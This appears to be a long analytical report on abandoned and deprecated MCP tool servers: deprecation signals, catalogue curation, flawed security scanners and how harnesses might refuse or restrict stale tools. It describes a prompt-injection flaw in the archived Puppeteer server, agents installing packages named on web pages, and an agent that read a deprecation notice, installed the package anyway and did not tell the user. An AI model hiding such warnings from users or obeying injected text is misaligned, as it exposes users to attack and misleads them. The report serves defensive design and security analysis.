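Suppose a developer moves on from their calendar server to a better one, adds a notice to the old server's README, and archives its repository on GitHub. A user's harness starts the old server from npm with a command that doesn't specify a version. The notice has to get through five steps to reach the model.

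1. **From the repository to the registries.** Neither npm nor the MCP registry changes its entry when an owner archives a repository. The author has to repeat the notice in both places, with a different command for each. Many authors won't. One developer told Zhong and colleagues that he no longer cared about the Python registry once he had announced a deprecation on GitHub.
2. **From the MCP registry to other catalogues.** The Model Context Protocol project intends harnesses to use downstream catalogues, which copy the official registry's data, and not to read the registry directly. It recommends that these catalogues keep each server's status up to date but doesn't require it. If a catalogue copies the entry once and never checks again, the calendar server stays "active" there.
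3. **From npm to the installer.** If the author did deprecate the package on npm, npx prints the message when it downloads the server. On later launches it may reuse a stored copy, in which case it downloads nothing and prints nothing.
4. **From the installer to the harness.** The message goes to the error output of the launched program, alongside its ordinary log messages. MCP allows a harness to record this output, show it or ignore it. A user who never opens the log won't see the warning.
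5. **From the harness to the model.** The model sees only each tool's name, description and input format, so the old calendar tool looks the same as it did before.

A coding agent that runs the installation command itself skips the fourth and fifth steps, because the command's output goes straight into the model's context. The agent may still install the package after seeing the notice.

Users don't install a remote server, so its operator can't warn them with npm's deprecation message, but can put a warning in the results that the server returns. One server listed by Glama does this with a field that contains the names of the deprecated tool and its replacement, so that the model can tell the user. However, this warning arrives only after the old tool has run.

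A tool's author could also publish a final version with a deprecation notice in the tool's description, which the model reads before choosing a tool. Users who have pinned an older version won't receive it. A harness with strict security checks might well block the notice, because an attacker who wants an agent to switch to a malicious tool would write much the same text.

Few people seem to have used the MCP registry's status field before February, when publishers became able to set it themselves. *MCP Registry API*, an undated guide by portel-dev, describes the field as not useful because every server showed "active", but the guide may predate that change.

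### MCP's deprecation policy

The Model Context Protocol project adopted a formal deprecation policy for its own features in 2026. Until then, it had handled each case separately. For example, it added a way to send requests in batches in March 2025 and removed it that June without a warning period.

Under the policy, every feature of the core specification is active, deprecated or removed. Deprecating a feature requires a formal proposal that gives a reason and either a migration path or a statement that users don't need one. Any replacement named in the proposal must be available by the time the deprecation takes effect. The feature then stays in the specification for at least 12 months after the release of the first version that marks it as deprecated. The project can shorten this to 90 days if the feature has a serious security flaw that can't be fixed in place. Removal is never automatic,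 so a deprecated feature may remain for much longer.

A single page lists every deprecated feature with its replacement and earliest removal date. The most fully supported official development kits must also mark these features as deprecated in their code, and should print a warning when a program uses one. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features*, part of the Python kit's documentation, lists five features that the July 2026 version retires. The kit still supports all five and warns about each.

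Zuplo notes that the same version also removed sessions and the opening handshake without deprecating them first, so the notice period doesn't rule out sudden breaking changes.

The policy covers only the specification, not registries or servers that other people write, so the author of the calendar server can shut it down at any time without breaking any MCP rule. Its warnings go to developers who are still working with the official kits, so if a server's author has left, nobody will see them. The project considered having servers and harnesses send each other deprecation warnings in MCP messages, but left that for a later proposal.

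Nwodo (2026), in *MCP Just Handed You a Deprecation Policy. Steal It*, argues that organisations should apply the same rules to their own tools. Nwodo describes a common failure in which a team adds a new version of a tool but leaves the old one running so that nothing breaks. Agents keep calling the old one, which returns slightly wrong answers, and nobody knows who is responsible for it. Nwodo proposes giving each tool a named owner, a recorded version and, when a team replaces it, a published end date. This is practical inside a company, where somebody can assign a new owner, but it doesn't help with a stranger's server whose only owner has disappeared.

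### What a usable signal would contain

A signal that a harness could act on needs at least five fields. For the calendar server, they might look like this:

| Field | Example | In the MCP registry now? |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Deprecated | Yes |
| Reason | Replaced by a newer server | Only as free text |
| Date | 1 November 2026 | Yes, for the latest change |
| Successor | The new server's exact registry name | Only as free text |
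| Severity | Low, no known security flaw | Only as free text |

A harness can't decide how to respond from the deprecated status alone, because people deprecate software for very different reasons. Cogo and colleagues read 381 npm deprecation messages and found that about a third gave no reason and half named no replacement. Where developers deprecated a whole package and explained why, 49% had withdrawn it and 45% had replaced it. Most of the replaced packages had only moved or changed their name. Where developers deprecated particular releases, 63% of the explanations concerned a defect. A harness that treated all deprecations alike would either interrupt users over a name change or give only a mild warning about a dangerous flaw.

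A fixed list of reasons would be easier for authors than a blank message box. NuGet, the package system for Microsoft's .NET software, already offers two standard reasons and a free-text option, and prompts authors for a replacement. It had the most complete deprecation features of the eight package systems that Cogo and colleagues compared. A fixed list might also help the 38% of developers in the Python survey who didn't know how to announce a deprecation.

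The successor field, which names a tool's replacement, carries the most risk, because an attacker who took over a publisher's account could use it to send every user to a malicious server. The MCP registry's maintainers left the field out to avoid complications such as chains of successors and the transfer of trust from one server to the next. Their caution is reasonable, but the attacker could still name the malicious server in the free-text message. A structured field would at least let a harness recognise the recommendation and treat the successor as a new tool that needs its own review and approval.

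The severity rating should describe the known danger of continuing to use the tool, and somebody has to update the rating after the maintainer leaves. If a researcher finds a serious flaw in the calendar server a year from now, its author may not be there to raise the rating from "low" to "high". The registry or an outside security team would need permission to change it, and the record should show who did.

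Only a tool's author, or a registry with good evidence, should mark the tool as deprecated. If the author hasn't answered several messages, a registry could give the tool a separate status, such as "no response". Users would then know that the registry had inferred the status, and an author who returned could correct it.

The record should also identify the server, version or single tool it covers. Since an author can deprecate a tool long after people have installed it, harnesses would have to check the record at installation and regularly afterwards.

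## Choosing and pruning what goes into a tool catalogue

A catalogue's operators can act on a neglected tool even if its author has disappeared. They decide whether to list a tool (admission), how prominently to show it (ranking), whether to examine it again later (continued checking) and when to take it out (removal). People call all four curation, but a catalogue with strict admission rules may do little afterwards. Most neglect begins after admission, so for stale tools the later checks matter more than the admission rules.

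### Five catalogues and their rules

The table follows the operators' own descriptions, which don't show how consistently they apply their rules.

| Catalogue | Admission | Ranking | Continued checking | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official MCP registry | Publisher proves control of the account or domain in the server's name | Left to other catalogues | Very little | Illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work |
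| Glama (open directory) | Submitter has write access to the code | Hides servers that it can't build | New scan after each code change or rebuild | Malicious servers, after a review |
| Anthropic's directory | Automated screening, with closer review for some | By use | Anthropic may review at any time | Possible for unreliable or non-compliant tools |
| OpenAI's directory | Verified identity and a review | OpenAI picks a few for the main pages | Regular checks of tool definitions | Possible for "inactive, unstable, or non-compliant" tools |
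| An organisation's private list | Administrator decides | Usually none | Up to the administrator | Administrator can block a tool |

The official registry has the loosest rules. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* advises users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The policy prohibits servers that don't work, but this rule seems to have had little effect. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 local npm servers at random from the registry, and only 195 ran. Some of the others may have needed a key or setting that the test didn't supply.

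Glama builds each open-source server in an isolated environment and watches which files and web addresses it tries to reach. It rescans the server whenever the code changes. An abandoned server's code doesn't change, so its results date from the last commit unless Glama rebuilds it. The listing shows the date of the last scan.

OpenAI regularly compares each remote server's tool definitions with the approved ones, according to OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*. If a description changes, users keep the old one until the new one passes automated checks. OpenAI doesn't keep a copy of the server's code, so code changes reach users immediately. To move a server to another domain, a developer has to resubmit it as a new product. This rule wouldn't stop someone who bought the approved domain after it lapsed.

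Anthropic requires developers to maintain their software and to build local servers with "reasonably current versions of all dependencies", but under its directory terms it has no obligation to monitor what it lists. When a provider changes a server's address, Anthropic leaves existing users connected to the old address until they remove the server and add it again. If the provider later gives up the old address's domain, whoever registers it next could receive those users' connections.

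An organisation has more control over its own list. In Claude Code, an administrator can restrict staff to a fixed set of servers or block particular ones, and Anthropic says nothing overrides a block. GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) describes similar controls for GitHub Copilot. Both products can match a server by its web address, its start command or its name. Matching by name gives no security, because users choose the names. Matching by command is stricter, but it checks only the command's text, not the code the command fetches. If the command doesn't specify a version, the approval also covers any version the author publishes later.

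Some private registries hide retired tools. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) describes a private registry for whole agents, where searches return only published entries, not deprecated ones. This stops new users from finding a retired agent, though anyone who saved its address may still be able to call it.

### What a badge certifies

A badge can mean that someone has checked a tool's publisher, its code or its behaviour. The official registry checks only the publisher. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* explains that a server's name is tied to a GitHub account or domain that the publisher has verified, and that the registry leaves code scanning to others. The new owner of a lapsed domain could presumably pass the same check.

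OpenAI verifies the identity of the person or business, then reviews the tool definitions and the results of test requests. Anthropic's "Verified" label mainly covers behaviour, which reviewers check with a functional test of each tool. Anthropic warns that the label "isn't a security audit" and that tools can change after the review. But a different version of the same page, *Connector verification*, describes the review as covering "quality and security", so some users may have thought the checkmark meant more than it does. "Community" connectors get only an initial screening.

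Glama examines code and behaviour most directly. But its published quality score measures how well a tool's description explains the tool, so a clearly described tool with a serious flaw can still score well. On a private list, what approval tells users depends on what the administrator checked. Cline, which makes a coding assistant, advises administrators to read the source code and check for active maintenance before they approve a server.

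None of these badges guarantees that somebody will repair the tool next year.

### Scanners that flag almost every server

No catalogue has enough staff to read the code of tens of thousands of servers, so operators are likely to rely on automated scanners. Chen, An and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking MCP Security*, tested how reliable these scanners are. They built MCPZoo, a collection of 64,611 different servers, and got at least 37,288 of them running to observe them in use. Existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky, but when the researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct. Results were also inconsistent between scanners.

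Half or more of the servers could still be risky, because one server can have many alerts. If a server has five independent alerts, each with an even chance of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct is 97% (1 − 0.5^5). The study shows that the scanners are unreliable, but not how many servers are dangerous.

A scanner that flags nearly everything gives a curator almost no information. Suppose 200 of 1,000 servers are dangerous, and a scanner flags 969 servers, including all 200. Before the scan, each server had a 20% chance of being dangerous. After it, a flagged server has a 20.6% chance (200 ÷ 969). The curator then has three poor options:

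- Rejecting every flagged server leaves a catalogue of 31 and excludes 769 sound ones.
- Reviewing every flagged server by hand takes 97% of the work that the scanner was meant to save.
- Admitting flagged servers anyway makes the scan pointless, and staff may get used to ignoring its warnings.

Authors also have little reason to fix a problem if nearly every competing server has the same warning.

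The example is optimistic, since real scanners also miss dangerous servers. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) reports that a scanner called mcp-scan detected four of 120 deliberately malicious servers. Newer versions may do better.

False alarms often come from matching words without understanding what a tool is for. In *MCP Server Security Audit 2026*, Cankurt examined 33 local servers and considered only 6 of 27 pattern matches real concerns. Eight matches were prompt-injection warnings, all triggered by ordinary instructions to call one function before another. Another nine flagged a browser tool for taking screenshots and running scripts, which it was designed to do.

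The choice of scanner can therefore decide what a catalogue contains. Schipper (2026), in *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts*, reports that his scanner puts 63% of servers in its lowest risk band. He notes that most dashboards give the same green mark to a server that passed a check and one that nobody checked. His site labels unchecked servers "insufficient evidence", a label that applied to 1,944 of 74,101 servers in September 2026. He also classed 20,417 of his grades as out of date, because his scanner can't keep up with changes to the servers.

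A second automated check can reduce the manual work. In Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, an AI agent flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities in MCP servers, and another agent removed about 2,500 obvious errors. A different model then checked 2,287 of the remaining findings and kept 438 (19%) for people to review. This makes the workload manageable, but the reviewers would miss any real flaws among the other 81%.

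### Scoring servers by the type of flaw

Instead of a pass or fail, a curator could use a score that ranks servers by how serious their flaws are. Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-in-SoS*, propose one based on two public databases, which describe types of software weakness and the attacks that exploit them. For each type of weakness:

risk = (likelihood of attack × likelihood of exploitation × number of stages at which it can enter the software) × (severity × number of possible consequences)

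On the resulting scale, SQL injection has a risk of 83.3, missing authorization 33.3 and exposure of sensitive information 16.7. The score for a whole server is:

server score = root mean square of the risks × log₁₀(number of findings + 1)

The root mean square is an average that gives extra weight to high values. The logarithm keeps a large number of findings from dominating the score. Three invented servers show how this works:

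| Findings | Root mean square | Server score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 SQL injections | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| 99 missing authorizations | 33.3 | 66.6 |
| 9 SQL injections and 90 information exposures | 29.7 | 59.5 |

The first server scores higher than the second with far fewer findings, which is sensible. But the third server gets the lowest score even though it has all the flaws of the first and 90 more, because the milder flaws reduce the average. A curator should look at the worst findings as well as the total. Kumar and colleagues also define a simple weighted sum, which rises with every added flaw.

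A scan of 222 Python servers with more than 100 GitHub stars found at least one weakness in 191 of them (86%). Most of the servers fell into the two highest of five risk bands, so excluding those bands would remove almost as much of a catalogue as filtering with the scanners in MCPZoo would. The bands are also relative, because the formula gives the safest server in the sample 0 and the riskiest 100. A server can therefore change bands when others join the sample.

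The score is more useful for deciding which servers to review first. It doesn't measure what a server can access in a particular setup, which Kumar and colleagues acknowledge can matter greatly. It also doesn't account for whether anyone would fix the flaws.

### What happens when a catalogue removes software

Linux distributions have pruned their catalogues for decades. In Debian, a package is orphaned when its maintainer gives it up, but that alone isn't grounds for removal. Debian's *Package removal efforts* recommends removing a package if it has serious bugs, its maintainer shows no interest and nobody else takes over. It also suggests removing packages without users. One Debian list of removal candidates is limited to packages that were last uploaded before 2018 and have fewer than 200 reported installations, among other criteria. Harmless orphans can stay for many years. Debian's *Orphaned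 packages, by age* includes a Japanese input system that has had no maintainer for 6,462 days, or almost 18 years.

Debian can remove packages with serious bugs much sooner. Once such a bug has been open for at least two weeks, Debian starts a timer for automatic removal from its next release. The timer runs for 15 days if no other package depends on the faulty one, and 30 days if others do, to give the maintainers of those packages time to adapt.

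People who would maintain a package can miss even a month's notice of its removal. In January 2018, a Debian contributor who wanted to adopt a package found that it had been removed five weeks after somebody requested its removal. Rönnquist (2018) replied that a program already warned people when a package on their own computer was orphaned or at risk. In a related discussion, another contributor argued for faster removals because shipping a hopeless package is "a disservice to the users", but added that orphaned packages often still work (Debian mailing list, 2018).

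Apple has a similar policy for its App Store. In 2022 it told developers that it might remove apps that had gone three years without an update and had almost no downloads, and gave them 90 days to release a new version. People who had already installed the apps could keep them. Some independent developers objected that their games were finished and didn't need updates.

Removing software that other programs fetch automatically can do much more damage. According to Mens and Decan, the removal of a tiny package called left-pad from npm in March 2016 disrupted popular web applications, including Facebook and Netflix. They cite an estimate that removing one trivial package can affect about 29% of the npm ecosystem.

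A harness usually starts an MCP server from npm or connects to its web address, so deleting the server's catalogue entry protects new users and breaks little, but leaves existing users with the old tool. Deleting the npm package breaks the server for every harness that downloads it afresh. A sensible order is to hide a neglected tool from search first, then block new installations if it has a serious flaw, and withdraw the package only if it is malicious.

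These examples show what removal can break, but there is much less evidence on how much safer it makes users.

### Adopting tools and repairing them with AI

Removal is unnecessary if someone else takes over the tool. In joeyh.name's *the fate of the orphans*, a Debian developer who had given up many packages later found that others were maintaining more than half of them. Debian is an established distribution with many volunteers, so an obscure MCP server may be less likely to find a new maintainer.

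Mens and Decan recommend community organisations in which volunteers maintain abandoned packages together, which is safer than handing a package to one stranger. Besides event-stream, they describe XZ Utils, a compression program used in Linux distributions. An attacker spent two years gaining the trust of its overstretched maintainer, took over the work and added a backdoor, which was discovered in March 2024. An organisation can make such an attack harder by requiring two people to approve each release.

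AI could greatly reduce the work that adoption takes. Chen and colleagues built MCPZoo with a group of AI agents that set up servers from their code, then diagnosed and repaired failures until the servers ran. About 58% of the collection ran, compared with 49% of the servers that Afsar tested without repairs. The two collections differ, so the gap doesn't measure how much the repairs helped. Making a server start is also easier than making it secure, and even human maintainers' fixes for MCP flaws don't always work.

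Someone still has to review and release an AI-written repair. The reviewer should reproduce the original flaw, confirm that the repair fixes it and check that the tool's normal functions still work. An AI model can help with these tests, but a model that reviews its own repair may repeat its original mistake.

Releasing the repair is harder, because the absent author may be the only person with the right to publish under the tool's name. If the registry transfers the name to an adoption group, people who accept automatic updates will get the repair, but an attacker posing as a volunteer would get the same access. Publishing under a new name avoids this risk, but existing users have to find the new version and switch. Without the original author's consent, it is usually better to publish under a new name and put a warning on the old entry. If the flaw is severe and the tool is widely used,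 a transfer may still be justified after a public notice period and an independent review.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers that supply software in the EU as part of a commercial activity to keep it secure. They must deal with vulnerabilities throughout a support period of at least five years, or the product's expected period of use if that is shorter, and must tell buyers when support will end. Under the Act's original timetable, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and the main requirements, including support periods, apply from 11 December 2027.

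The Act generally doesn't apply to unpaid authors, because it doesn't treat publishing free, open-source software as a commercial activity if the author makes no money from it. A volunteer can therefore publish an MCP server and stop maintaining it. Hosting that server in an open repository doesn't by itself make the repository's operator responsible either. Foundations that provide sustained support for open-source software intended for commercial use have lighter duties, with no five-year minimum.

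A company that builds a volunteer's server into its own product becomes responsible for handling vulnerabilities in that server and has to keep a list of the product's components. A harness maker that includes a server with its product would probably have these duties, but probably not if a user installed the same server separately. Stand-alone remote services are mostly outside the Act unless a product needs them to work.

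The Act will therefore help most with connectors from companies, which are already more likely to have paid maintainers. A catalogue could go further by asking every publisher for a support end date and letting volunteers answer "none".

### Keeping rare tools by limiting what they can do

Strict catalogues are much smaller than open ones. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) gathered 414,733 records from 17 marketplaces, though many must describe the same servers. The security company PromptArmor counted 487 connectors in Claude's directory. Someone who needs to search a regional archive or control an unusual laboratory instrument may find a tool for it only in the open catalogues.

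Afsar provides some evidence that these tools aren't interchangeable. None of the 2,766 tools on the servers that ran was a near-duplicate of a tool by another author. This makes mass copying unlikely, but the sample was a small part of the registry, so many of the tools could still have one or two substitutes outside the sample.

Admission rules can also favour large vendors. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* exclude products that mainly serve as unofficial connectors to another company's service. This keeps out impostors, but it also stops volunteers from listing a connector for a small archive that never publishes its own. Anthropic charges no listing fee and says every developer goes through the same review. But it requires a support contact, documentation and a test account with sample data, which a company can provide more easily than a hobbyist. It chooses connectors for closer review by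 how useful they are to Claude users, so specialised ones may never get a checkmark.

A catalogue can keep rare tools without trusting them fully if harnesses give less-checked tools fewer permissions. Labels don't do this by themselves. Once a user connects a Community connector in Claude, its tools have the same access as those of any other connector the user grants. Rhumb, a company that sells services for agents, suggests restricting low-trust servers to tools that only read information. One possible scheme goes further:

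| Tier | Checks | Permissions | If the maintainer leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreviewed | Known publisher, server runs | One approved website, no private files or passwords | Stays unless someone finds a serious flaw |
| Reviewed | A person has read the code and pinned its dependencies | Chosen files or one account, read-only | Moves to "unreviewed" when the review is out of date |
| Maintained | Reviewed code and a maintainer who answers security reports | Can make changes, with approval for irreversible ones | Moves to "reviewed" |

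The archive search tool could run in the lowest tier, with access only to the archive's website. If it later became malicious, it could return false results but couldn't read the user's documents.

Limits on a tool have to come from outside it. MCP lets authors mark a tool as read-only, but Afsar found that 58.8% of tools in the random sample lacked such optional safety labels, and a dishonest author can add false ones. A harness can run a local server in a container that blocks access to other files and websites. *AgentBound* (2025) argues for enforcing security limits on MCP servers. With a remote server, the user can only limit the data sent to it and the access granted at sign-in.

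A tool with almost no permissions can still cause harm by returning wrong answers, as the currency tool with frozen rates did, or by passing on a prompt injection. So once an agent has used an unreviewed tool, the harness should require approval before the agent sends data or money anywhere, even through a well-maintained tool.

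## Agents that refuse, replace or warn about stale tools

When an agent is about to use a stale tool, the harness can refuse to run it, replace it, ask the user, or run it with less access. The right response depends mostly on how much damage the tool could do and what the agent would do without it. Agents in several popular harnesses install retired MCP servers, and at least one did so after reading the warning.

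### How agents come to choose stale tools

If a developer asks a coding agent for a tool without naming a package, the model often supplies a name from its training data. Much of that data may recommend a package that the publisher has retired since the data was collected.

Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, reports that Glow Labs, the research group of the security company Glow, found transcripts of real coding sessions in which agents installed or suggested deprecated MCP servers. Glow Labs calls this pattern MCPhantom. In 98% of those sessions, the agent appears to have taken the server's name from the model's training data. In the other 2%, the user had asked for the old package by name. The sessions involved Claude Code, Cursor, Codex CLI, Claude Cowork and Claude chat, with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

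In one session, a developer wanted a server for GitHub. GitHub maintains its own, but the agent chose an older one that Anthropic had published as a reference example. That server's repository is archived and, according to a notice there, will get no more security updates.

Glow Labs counted only sessions in which the agent chose a deprecated server, and in 98% of those the model appears to have recalled the server's name. The figure doesn't measure how often agents choose deprecated servers. It could be 98% whether they did so in 200 of 10,000 sessions or in 5,000. Glow Labs also had to infer that the model recalled the name, because a transcript shows the name the model wrote but not where the model got it.

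The deprecated packages that Glow Labs counted have had more than 17.3 million npm downloads since July 2025, or about a million a month. Five of them are among npm's top 100 MCP packages. Agents didn't necessarily choose the packages each time, since a harness with an old settings file can download the same server repeatedly. But the total does show that use continued long after the publishers stopped work.

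Glow Labs also found four high-severity flaws in the reference servers. The worst is in the Puppeteer server, which lets an agent operate a web browser. A prompt injection can make the agent start a different program instead of the browser and run any command the attacker chooses. The developer has approved only web browsing, but the harness accepts the call because it goes to the approved tool. The maintainers closed Glow Labs' report of the flaw as out of scope. They replied that they had archived the server in May 2025 and nobody maintains it, so that repository will never contain a fix. As of November 2026, there was no sign that attackers had used the flaw.

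Glow benefits from concern about such servers. Its product blocks risky software, according to *Ex-Meta founder's Glow raises $180M for AI endpoint security* (Dina, 2026). Outsiders can check the archived repository and the download counts, but the 98% figure depends on which transcripts Glow Labs chose and how it read them.

Agents also take package names from websites. Some sites publish a guide for language models called llms.txt. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) describes researchers who examined 8,265 of these guides. In 120 of them, each on a different site, they found names of packages or domains that nobody had registered. They registered a handful of the names and published packages that would contact their server when run. Within an hour, a computer at a Fortune 500 company contacted the server, and a few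 dozen more responses followed. Records of what had started the installations showed that coding agents were involved, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex.

The experiment shows that agents will install a package because a web page mentions it. Although it involved an unregistered name rather than a retired tool, an out-of-date page could lead an agent to a stale tool in the same way, even if the model's training data is recent.

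Telling agents to look up a package before installing it isn't enough. Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at Glow, told Zorz that in one session an agent checked npm, read that the package was deprecated, and then installed it without telling the user.

### Four responses

A harness that finds a stale tool has four basic options:

| Response | What the harness does | With the Puppeteer server |
|---|---|---|
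| Refuse | Doesn't install or call the tool, and gives the reason | The agent has no browser and has to tell the user |
| Substitute | Offers another tool for the same job | The agent gets a maintained browser server |
| Warn and ask | Shows the user the tool's status and waits for an answer | The user decides whether the task is worth the risk |
| Reduce permissions | Runs the tool with less access | The browser runs in a container without the user's files |

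A harness can combine them, for example by refusing the old tool and offering a substitute in the same message.

Substitution is easiest when the old tool's publisher has named a successor. Unity, which makes software for building video games, has deprecated the MCP server in its AI Assistant package. The official replacement is a command in Unity's free command-line program, and agents connect to it in the same way (IndieBots, *Unity's MCP server is deprecated*, 2026). People who connect through another developer's server don't have to change anything, so a harness that warned every Unity user would warn many of them needlessly.

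If a stale tool has no named successor, the harness has to determine whether another tool does the same job. Even a suitable replacement can be safer but lower the agent's success rate, since agents tend to do worse when tools differ from the ones their tasks were designed for.

In September 2026, the coding harness Codeep removed five unmaintained servers from its installation list, according to Codeep's *v3.6.1* (2026). The servers for GitHub, GitLab, Postgres and Slack were deprecated on npm, and the one for SQLite was archived on PyPI. Codeep also replaced its entry for Brave Search with the server Brave publishes.

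This protects new users who install from the list. Anyone who had already installed one of the five servers has to read the release notes and remove it by hand. Cohen argues that harness makers should deal with existing installations as well as new ones. A harness already has to start each server, so it could check the server's status then.

### Where to enforce the response

The model is the least reliable place to guard against stale tools. Cohen expects agents to keep installing old packages for as long as models know their names, and thinks companies are unlikely to retrain models just to fix this, because retraining is expensive. New models come out often, with more recent training data, but each has its own cut-off date, and old tutorials stay online. Telling an agent to check a package's status costs much less than retraining, but the agent in Cohen's example ran the check and ignored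 the result.

The harness is better placed because it can stop a server before any of the server's code runs. A program that compares a status field with a rule also can't be talked out of its decision by a prompt injection. To work well, the check needs several features:

- It has to read more than one signal. The Puppeteer server's repository was archived, but its maintainers had only said that they would look into marking the npm package as deprecated. A check that relied on npm alone could have let the server through.
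- It has to cover commands that the agent runs itself. Otherwise an agent with command-line access can start the refused server with npx.
- It has to show warnings to the user directly. If the harness gives the warning only to the model, the model may leave it out of its answer.

Cohen objects that this approach "works only if every harness does it", because harnesses without the check remain open to stale tools. This is right about the ecosystem as a whole, but a harness maker can protect its own users without waiting for its competitors. The exception is someone who uses two harnesses on one computer, because the unprotected one can still run the old server with access to the same files.

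Protection differs a great deal between harnesses. In tests with malicious servers, OX Security found that GitHub Copilot showed an explicit warning, while Windsurf, another coding tool, let an attacker run code without any click from the user. Of the registries it tested, only GitHub's managed registry blocked its malicious submission. These tests didn't involve stale tools, but a harness that doesn't warn about a malicious server probably won't warn about a neglected one either.

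A change to a registry can affect the users of every harness at once. If npm refused to install a deprecated package, agents that recalled its name could no longer install it. But this would also break working software that depends on the package, as the removal of left-pad did.

Registries also cannot fix some problems. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* describes a flaw in Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Gemini that let an attacker swap a trusted plugin, even one the user had pinned, for a malicious one. AIR, which sells security scanning for agents, reports that no marketplace could fix the flaw, so users had to update each harness.

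Companies can't count on their existing security software to catch stale servers. Monitoring software on a developer's computer detects a trusted program installing a public package, which looks routine. A scanner that reads a project's dependency list won't find the server, because npx runs it without adding it to the list. The four flaws Glow Labs found don't have CVE numbers, so a search for known vulnerabilities would miss them.

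Cohen says only a repair by the package's owners would protect people who keep using the old servers. That would be the best outcome, but the owners have already declined to make one, and it wouldn't reach users who have pinned an old version. Reducing permissions also protects people who keep an old server, and it doesn't require the owners to act.

The most practical arrangement is for registries to publish each tool's status and for harnesses to act on it. If all harnesses read the same records, a publisher only has to report a tool's retirement once, and each harness maker can still choose how strict to be.

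### A rule for deciding

A stale tool is worth calling only if it is better than the alternatives, one of which is to do the task by hand. Each option has a value:

value = benefit − (chance of harm × cost of harm)

The agent should take the option with the highest value. The table applies this rule to a tool that looks up the weather and one that pays invoices. All the numbers are invented and apply to a single call. The benefit is the time saved over doing the task by hand, minus a share of any time spent setting up a new tool.

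| Option | Benefit | Chance of harm | Cost of harm | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stale weather tool | €0.50 | 1 in 1,000 | €20 | €0.48 |
| Maintained weather tool | €0.20 | 1 in 10,000 | €20 | €0.20 |
| Check the weather by hand | €0 | None | None | €0 |
| Stale payment tool | €5 | 1 in 1,000 | €10,000 | −€5 |
| Maintained payment tool | €4 | 1 in 10,000 | €10,000 | €3 |
| Pay by hand | €0 | None | None | €0 |

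The agent should use the stale weather tool but replace the stale payment tool. If no maintained payment tool exists, it should refuse and leave the payment to the user. It should treat the two stale tools differently because, although they are equally likely to cause harm, harm from the payment tool would be more serious.

An agent should compare a stale tool with the alternatives even when the tool's benefit exceeds its expected harm. If the stale payment tool's chance of harm were only 1 in 4,000, its expected harm would be €2.50 and its net value €2.50. It would then be better than paying by hand, but the maintained tool, at €3, would still be the best choice.

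The weather example assumes that the tool can only look up the weather. If it runs with the user's full permissions and a flaw could expose €10,000 worth of files, the value of calling it would fall to −€9.50, and the agent shouldn't call it. A tool should count as read-only only if the harness restricts it to reading, because the Puppeteer server was also supposed to do nothing but browse.

Restricting a stale tool's permissions limits the harm it can do. Suppose the company lets the stale payment tool use only an account that never holds more than €200. If €200 is the most the company can lose, the expected harm falls to €0.20 and the value of using the tool rises to €4.80 for invoices small enough to pay this way. That is more than the maintained tool is worth with full access. The bank or the harness has to enforce the limit.

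Which tool is the better choice can also change after installation. If a researcher publishes a flaw in the weather tool and the chance of harm rises to 1 in 50, the tool's value drops to €0.10, and the maintained tool becomes the better choice. A harness should therefore repeat the check whenever a tool's status changes or a new flaw becomes public.

Nobody knows the chance of harm for most tools, but it can be easier to work out the chance at which the decision would change. The stale payment tool is a better choice than the maintained one only if its chance of harm is below 1 in 5,000, and few people could say with confidence that an unmaintained tool is that safe. The user or the organisation should set the figures for possible losses, because a model trying to finish a task may underestimate them.

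### Refusing a finished tool

A harness that refuses every tool without recent changes will refuse some that are finished and don't need changes. This hurts users most when the tool has no replacement. Refusals can also make users less safe if they switch to a harness that doesn't check whether tools are maintained.

Remote servers that handle sign-ins need updates as MCP's authentication rules change. Dhamsania (2026) points out in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that older servers may not have kept up. Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the July 2026 version also moved responsibility for security from the protocol to the developers who use it. An abandoned server has no developer to take on that responsibility.

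Kale also expects MCP's new deprecation policy to keep the July rules in place until at least mid-2027, so a server that already follows them could go without protocol changes for a while and still be sound.

Inactivity alone is a poor reason to refuse a tool. A harness should refuse a tool if its publisher has retired it or it has a serious unpatched flaw, unless limits on its access make the danger acceptable. If a tool has only been inactive for a long time, running it with fewer permissions does less damage if the harness has misjudged the tool. The user, but not the agent, should be able to overrule a refusal.

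### Too many warnings

People stop reading warnings that appear constantly and rarely matter. Vaidya and colleagues found that about 61% of npm packages had gone a year without a release. If the same were true of a similar share of agent tools, a harness that warned about all of them would warn about most of what its users install.

The timing of warnings also affects how often they interrupt the user. If a user has eight stale tools and the agent calls each one five times a day, warning at every call produces 40 interruptions a day. The agent could instead warn when the user first enables each tool, and again only if the tool's status gets worse. That would produce eight warnings in total if no tool's status worsened.

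The harness also has to choose which tools to mention. The study behind Abandabot, a system that warns developers about abandoned dependencies, examined which abandonments matter to a particular project. It included interviews with 22 people and an evaluation with 124 participants. The same question applies to agents, because an abandoned package can be a serious problem for one user and irrelevant to another. An abandoned PDF converter matters more to a law firm that opens documents from strangers than to someone who converts only their own notes.

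An agent's harness already has much of the information it needs to decide how urgently to warn about a stale tool, including which tools the agent calls, what access they have, and which other tools are enabled with them. It could warn immediately about a stale tool that reads strangers' emails and can run commands, but only list a stale, unused calculator on a settings page.

A useful warning also helps the user decide what to do. Most people would have little idea how to respond to "This server is deprecated." A better message would state that the publisher stopped work on the server in May 2025, that the server can run programs on the user's computer, and that a maintained alternative is available.

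### Worse replacements

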